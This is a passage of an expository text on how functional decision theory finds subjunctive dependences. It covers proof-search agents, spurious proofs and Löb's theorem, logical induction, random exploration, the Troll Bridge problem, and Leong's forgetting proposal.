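An agent who traces her program back to its causes has trouble with the smoking lesion problem. If the lesion only makes her enjoy smoking more, it changes her program's input, and she can treat it as fixed. But if the lesion gives people a program that smokes, then when she imagines running such a program and asks why, she should raise her probability of having the lesion by some amount *h*. Her chance of cancer then goes up by 0.98 × *h*, which costs her $980,000 × *h*. This outweighs the $1,000 she gets from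 smoking when *h* is above about 0.00102. An agent who cooperates with her factory twin because she traces her program to its source would therefore also give up smoking on very weak evidence, whereas an FDT agent would cooperate and smoke. The proposal's defender acknowledges the resemblance to the smoking lesion problem and expects policy-dependent source code to have a lot in common with EDT.

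Tracing the program back can also lead the agent to consider worlds unlike its own. In an example from the same discussion, an agent has learned from long experience that the left path pays 10 and the right path pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite that experience. Perhaps agents with such code mostly come from worlds where this situation hardly ever arises and the right path usually pays 100. The agent might then go right because of a reward that its own world doesn't offer. The defender answers that it is at least as strange to imagine code built to pick the better path picking the worse one.

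Neither approach links twins whose programs have separate origins. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two species that independently adopt the same decision theory. If an agent from one species had run a different program, her counterpart in the other would still have run the old one, because the two programs have no shared design to which the difference could be traced. A defender might say that both species adopted the program because it is the best way to decide. But if it is a mathematical fact that the program is best, supposing otherwise means supposing something impossible, which these proposals were meant to avoid.

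The table shows what would be different on each supposition.

| | The agent's function returned something else | She ran a different program, whose causes she ignores | She ran a different program, which she traces to its causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast by a predictor who examined her program | different | different | different |
| Choice of a copy made from her | different | different | different |
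| Choice of a twin from the same factory | different | the same | different with probability *g* |
| Choice of a twin with a separate origin | different | the same | the same |
| Lesion that shapes her program | the same | the same | more or less likely |

The first column, for FDT, assumes that the predictor's model and the copies are exact. The three columns match for the predictor, so the proposals look like restatements of FDT in Newcomb's problem. They differ for twins, so the proposals that vary the agent's own program define a different relation from the 2017 one. When the agent ignores the causes of her program, everything that changes is an ordinary causal effect of the program she runs. A causal theorist could accept all these effects and disagree only about whether she should still be asking what her program causes once the predictor has left.

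An agent could try to restore the link by holding fixed that she and her twin run the same program. If she imagines running a different program, she must then imagine her twin running it too. But being certain that two things match isn't enough to justify holding the match fixed. For example, in XOR Blackmail, an agent who held fixed the match between paying and having no termites would pay.

A better repair is to suppose that every system that actually runs the agent's program had run some other program instead. This is possible, since each of those systems could have been built differently. Twins with separate origins would cooperate, the model in the predictor's head would change along with the agent, and termites and lesions would stay as they are. For exact copies, this gives FDT's verdicts without counterpossibles, so the impossible supposition may not be essential to the theory. The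 agent would still have to know which systems run her program, and what a near copy would have run instead. A causal theorist would also ask why the agent should imagine changes in distant machines that she can't affect. The only answer seems to be that they compute the same function she does, which is the idea FDT started from.

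## Finding the dependences by proof or by probability

Pearl developed a general account of how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment. Suppose, for example, that rain and a garden sprinkler are unrelated overall, but on days when the lawn is wet, finding the sprinkler off makes rain more likely. We would expect this pattern if rain and the sprinkler each wet the lawn, but not if a wet lawn caused both. An experimenter can then turn the sprinkler on to check whether it wets the lawn. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no comparable formal treatment exists for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, so their formula for FDT has to start from a finished graph.

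Researchers have tried two approaches that might let an agent do without the graph. She could prove what follows from each output of her function, or estimate it by assigning probabilities to mathematical claims.

### Proving what follows from an output

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an algorithm that works by proof. They present it as a version of updateless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT due to Wei Dai. The agent is a program, A. The world is another program, U, which calculates A's payoff and may run A along the way. A has the code of both programs and proceeds as follows:

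1. It lists the possible payoffs from best to worst.
2. For each payoff in turn, it goes through the available acts. For each act, it searches for a proof that if A returns that act, U returns that payoff. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.
3. It returns the act from the first proof it finds, or a default act if there are no proofs.

None of these steps refers to predictors or twins. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is perfect because she forecasts by running A. The world program then runs A once to decide whether to fill box B, runs it again to determine which boxes the agent takes, and pays out their contents.

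A starts with the best payoff, $1,001,000. To get it, A would have to return one-boxing on the first run and two-boxing on the second, so there is no genuine proof that either act yields it. A then moves on to $1,000,000 and proves that U returns this amount if A returns one-boxing, because the first run fills box B and the second run takes it. A therefore takes one box.

In the 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares drew the arrow from the function to the forecast by hand, but here A derives the connection from the world's code. The proof would also work with a predictor's copy written in another programming language, if Peano arithmetic could show that the copy always gives the same output as A. Soares and Fallenstein see this as a major attraction. Someone using a graph has to find every copy of the agent before drawing the arrows, whereas A finds the copies in the course of the proof.

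The algorithm, A, can be run on a blackmail case. A blackmailer can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. He releases it only if he predicts, by running A, that the agent will pay. The best payoff is to lose nothing, and A can prove that refusing achieves this, because the blackmailer's instance of A would also refuse and he would not release the virus.

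The algorithm can still work with a fallible predictor or twin if the world program includes the error rate and returns an expected payoff. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does what A does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Mutual cooperation is worth 2, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 3 and cooperating with a defector 0. A can then prove that the expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting.

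But this works only because the opponent's program refers to A. If the opponent only resembles A, and nothing in its code is provably equivalent to A, there may be nothing to prove. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and that this control falls off sharply as the resemblance weakens. They ask how that would work. Proof search handles disguised exact copies well, but it doesn't answer their question about near copies.

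### The $5 bill and the $10 bill

Proof search can also fail when there is no predictor. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that values only money and has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The world program pays whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a fixed amount of time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A takes the $5, it gets *x*, and if A takes the $10, it gets *y*". If it finds one where *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

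Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5. Let S be the sentence "if A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose S is provable. A will find the proof and take the $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, and A does not take the $10.
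2. So if S is provable, S is true. A can follow this reasoning about its own code, and can therefore prove that if S is provable, S is true.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that anyone who can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" from suitable axioms can also prove S from them. So A can prove S, and it takes the $5.

Everything A has proved is true, but A mistakenly treats "if A takes the $10, it gets $0" as information about the $10 bill. The sentence is true only because A does not take the $10. Thinking longer would not help, since A would only confirm the proof.

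Benja Fallenstein first noticed that such proofs, which researchers call spurious, threaten this kind of agent. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the forum writer cousin_it (2012) gave a worked example in which a malicious program gives the agent a proof that a certain act is best. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and acts on it, although the act is bad.

The usual fix is to have the agent take any act that it proves it will not take, a rule called playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing payoffs, A looks for a proof that it will leave the $10. If it found one, it would take the $10 and make the proof's conclusion false. So as long as the axioms prove only truths, there is no such proof. There is also no proof of S, because A can easily prove that taking the $10 pays $10, and if it could also prove that taking the $10 pays $0, it could prove that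 it won't take the $10.

The search order similarly protects the algorithm that starts with the best payoff. Soares and Fallenstein credit the following argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If A could prove that it would not take some act, it could also prove, vacuously, that the act yields the best payoff on the list. It would then return either that act, which contradicts the first proof, or another act that it had proved yields the best payoff, and so would really get that payoff. In Newcomb's problem, nobody can get $1,001,000 from a perfect predictor, so A can't prove that it won't one-box or that it won't two-box.

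### What proofs leave out

These repairs protect an agent only when it reasons about its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein apply their algorithm to a program that always returns "low", in a world where "high" pays 3, "medium" pays 2 and "low" pays 1. The program provably never returns "medium", so the claim that returning "medium" would pay 3 is vacuously true. If the algorithm considers "medium" before "high", it picks "medium". They wonder whether a program this simple has options at all, any more than a rock with "low" written on it does.

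The calculator example that introduced subjunctive dependence has the same problem. Peano arithmetic proves what the sum is, so supposing a different sum leads to a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Proof search therefore finds sensible dependences on a function only while the reasoner can't prove what the function returns. This is enough for an agent that is still deciding, but not for one that later asks what a different output would have led to.

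The algorithm is also impossible to run, because A would need a halting oracle to know that no proof of a sentence exists. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice rather than a practical method. A program that acts on the first proofs it finds is easier to build, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that it isn't safe. In the simple world of the two bills, the shortest proofs are genuine. If someone replaces that world with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, a spurious proof can be shorter.

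Even genuine proofs can miss a dependence that seems real. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9 and expects it to write 1. The agent simulates him, sees the 9 and writes 1. From the human's code, it can prove that he writes 9 whatever it does. But he wrote 9 only because he expected this kind of agent to respond with 1. On the broad reading, his number arguably depends on how the agent's function behaves, much as the entry in Death's appointment book was supposed to. But he never ran the function, so proof search finds no connection.

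### Conditioning on the function's output

Yudkowsky and Soares mention a probabilistic alternative in a footnote. An agent could condition on the sentence "my function returns *a* on this input", just as an EDT agent conditions on her act, instead of intervening on a graph. They call this an evidential version of FDT. In Newcomb's problem, it gives the usual expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing without a graph.

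This version can avoid EDT's mistake in XOR Blackmail. In the footnote's formula, the agent's observations appear only in the function's input. She considers what to expect if her function returns "pay" on an input that includes the letter, but she doesn't update on the fact that the letter arrived. She therefore refuses, as an EDT agent would if she chose before any letter arrived.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't adopt this version because they have no definition of conditional probability that works when conditioning on false mathematical sentences. Under the ordinary rules of probability, an agent is certain of every logical truth. If it knows its own code, it is certain of what it will return and gives every other output probability 0. If it one-boxes, then the probability of a full box given two-boxing is undefined, because calculating it means dividing the probability of both by the probability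 of two-boxing, and both probabilities are 0.

The agent therefore needs probabilities for mathematical claims it has not yet settled. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method of assigning them, called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. The prices must be set so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. As a result, the price of every provable sentence approaches $1. The prices also reflect patterns long before anyone finds a proof. For example, each possible value of a very distant digit of pi should get a probability of about 10%.

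This is useful for finding dependences. Suppose an agent has seen two long programs give the same output thousands of times. Before either finishes its next calculation, the agent might assign 49.5% to both returning "cooperate", 49.5% to both returning "defect" and 0.5% to each kind of mismatch. Conditional on the first program returning "cooperate", the second then has a 99% chance of doing so too. The agent has learned this from experience, without a graph or a proof that the programs are equivalent. Logical induction could therefore detect dependences between some near copies that proof search misses, although its guarantees concern the long run and offer little assurance about any single choice.

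The conditional probabilities become unreliable as an act becomes unlikely. If the agent assigns two-boxing a probability of one in a million, an error of one in a million in the probability of "two-boxing and a full box" can move the conditional probability of a full box from 0 to 1. Experience won't correct the error, because a bet on what happens if the agent two-boxes is settled only when it two-boxes. A good decision-maker most needs to get these probabilities right, because it should become nearly certain that it won't take a bad option.

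Giving the agent a little uncertainty about its own behaviour is not enough either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between the $5 and $10 bills can still find the spurious proof within that 95%. If the uncertainty comes from possible hardware faults, the agent will expect unusual acts to coincide with broken hardware, as in the case of the cosmic ray and the hospital check-up.

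### Learning by taking acts at random

An agent could give every action a nonzero probability by occasionally choosing at random, at moments it can't foresee. Demski and Garrabrant say this lets it learn realistic consequences if it plays similar games often enough. But it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her code. She might get away with a single random theft because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but she wouldn't be hired if her policy were to steal.

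In Newcomb's problem, an agent can learn to two-box from its own random choices. Suppose the predictor can forecast what the agent normally does but not its random choices. An agent that normally takes one box gets $1,000,000, but gets $1,001,000 on the rare occasions when it randomly takes both. It concludes that two-boxing pays more and switches. From then on it normally gets $1,000 and gets nothing when it randomly takes one box, so it never has a reason to switch back.

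The random choice cuts the link between the act and the agent's usual reasoning, as Pearl's do-operator does in a causal model. This makes it a good experiment for measuring causal effects. It could detect the dependence that FDT relies on only if the randomness also affected the predictor's model, as it might if the agent and the model ran the same pseudo-random calculation.

### Troll Bridge

The most serious difficulty for both approaches comes from the Troll Bridge problem, which is based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. If the agent crosses and the agent's axioms are inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10 and staying is worth 0. The agent takes the act with the best payoff it can prove. As far as anyone knows, the axioms are consistent, so the bridge is safe.

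The agent nevertheless proves that crossing would yield −10. Suppose it had a proof that crossing yields −10, and crossed anyway. It would cross only if it had also proved a better payoff for crossing. From two different payoffs for the same act, it could prove that it doesn't cross, and by checking its own code it could prove that it does. The axioms would then be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross. Playing chicken doesn't help, because an agent that crosses after proving that it won't must also have inconsistent axioms.

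Staying put is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, because by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would have blown up seems wrong, because it reasons as if its choice to cross could make arithmetic inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a similar world, where crossing is worth 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and staying is worth 5. The post uses this example to argue against a conjecture of Garrabrant's that would have used the lengths of proofs to identify what really follows from an impossible supposition.

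Probabilities make the mistake worse. Consider an agent that is certain of whatever it can prove, takes the act with the highest expected payoff, and crosses if it ever gives crossing probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this last rule. An agent that thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But a similar argument makes this agent certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it would refuse even if an explosion took away only a millionth of a point. An agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, and then stop for good when it found the proof.

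One could defend the agent by saying that if only an inconsistent reasoner would cross, crossing is bad news about one's reasoning. But a chess player who evaluated a surprising move by assuming that only a lunatic would play it would never find out whether the move was good. The defence also sounds like the EDT agent's argument for not smoking, with an inconsistency in place of the lesion.

Troll Bridge is therefore a problem for the use of proof and conditioning to find dependences, not just for a detail of one algorithm. FDT was supposed to separate what depends on an agent's output from what the output is merely evidence for. An FDT agent who was given a graph would have no difficulty, since nobody would draw an arrow from her output to the consistency of arithmetic. She was meant to use proof or conditioning to work out which arrows to draw, but in this case they produce that arrow,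 which she should reject.

### Forgetting what the agent will do

Chris_Leong proposed a different approach in 2019. He thinks that supposing a function *f* returned *b* when it actually returns *a* makes sense only as a change to our picture of the world. To keep the picture consistent, he replaces *f* with a similar function that returns *b* on this input, and he does so in every process linked to the agent. This resembles supposing that every system running the agent's program had run a different program instead. He doesn't specify which similarities matter, and his method requires already knowing which processes are linked.

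His other idea is that an agent who knows too much about her own choice should forget some of it. In the choice between the $5 and $10 bills, she forgets everything about herself except that she takes the $5 with some probability *p*. Her expected payoff is then $10 − $5 × *p*, which is highest when *p* is 0. She can't construct a spurious proof because she no longer knows the facts it would require. Leong sees playing chicken as a trick that lets an agent act as though she had forgotten them.

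In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an agent who sees the million can only be a one-boxer, so Leong has her forget what she sees as well. She then compares one-boxers, who find a full box, with two-boxers, who find an empty one. But suppose one-boxers will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that she tries to maximize her payoff, she can't tell what she would choose later. Leong therefore evaluates all the choices together as one policy. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million, which pays $10,001,000 in total. The best policy that starts with one box pays $1,002,000.

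He also holds that dependence is relative to what someone knows. Suppose a predictor can tell each of two people either that the other will choose option A or that the other will choose the same as they do, and she knows that each will choose A in either case. If she tells one person the first fact and the other the second, only the second person will see the two choices as linked. This fits the example of the calculators on Mars and Venus, where only an observer who hadn't done the multiplication needed a node for the product.

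Leong calls his scheme informal, and what it mainly lacks is a rule for what to forget. He suggests forgetting whatever leaves a set of consistent scenarios to compare, and says that no forgetting is needed when more than one is already available. XOR Blackmail shows that consistency isn't enough. Once the letter has arrived, the agent can consistently suppose that she pays and has no termites, or that she refuses and has them. If she picks the better of these, she pays. To refuse, as FDT does, she has to forget that the letter came. The reason to forget it is that the letter depends on her output while the termites don't, so she would need to know the dependences already.

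### Work from 2025 and 2026

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) addresses a related problem. It represents a decision problem as a set of equations. To suppose an act, it replaces the act's equation with a fixed value, as Pearl does. The procedure is precise, but someone has to write the equations first.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent that considers an act it gives probability 0 concludes that it must be in a different universe from the one it believed in, and uses its prior probabilities over universes to work out which. The paper defines an equilibrium in which every agent makes its best response by this standard, and shows that mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once can be such an equilibrium.

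In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent who is certain that both twins cooperate must consider *y*, the probability that her twin would cooperate in the universes where she defects. With the usual payoffs, cooperation is stable if *y* is below 0.999. The agent needs no graph, but *y* comes from her prior. If that prior treated her twin's choice as independent of hers, *y* would be 1 and she would defect. The paper acknowledges that judging what would happen if an agent changed its behaviour requires assumptions. Both papers supply the dependences at the start, as equations or as prior probabilities, so neither changes the position that Yudkowsky and Soares described in 2017.
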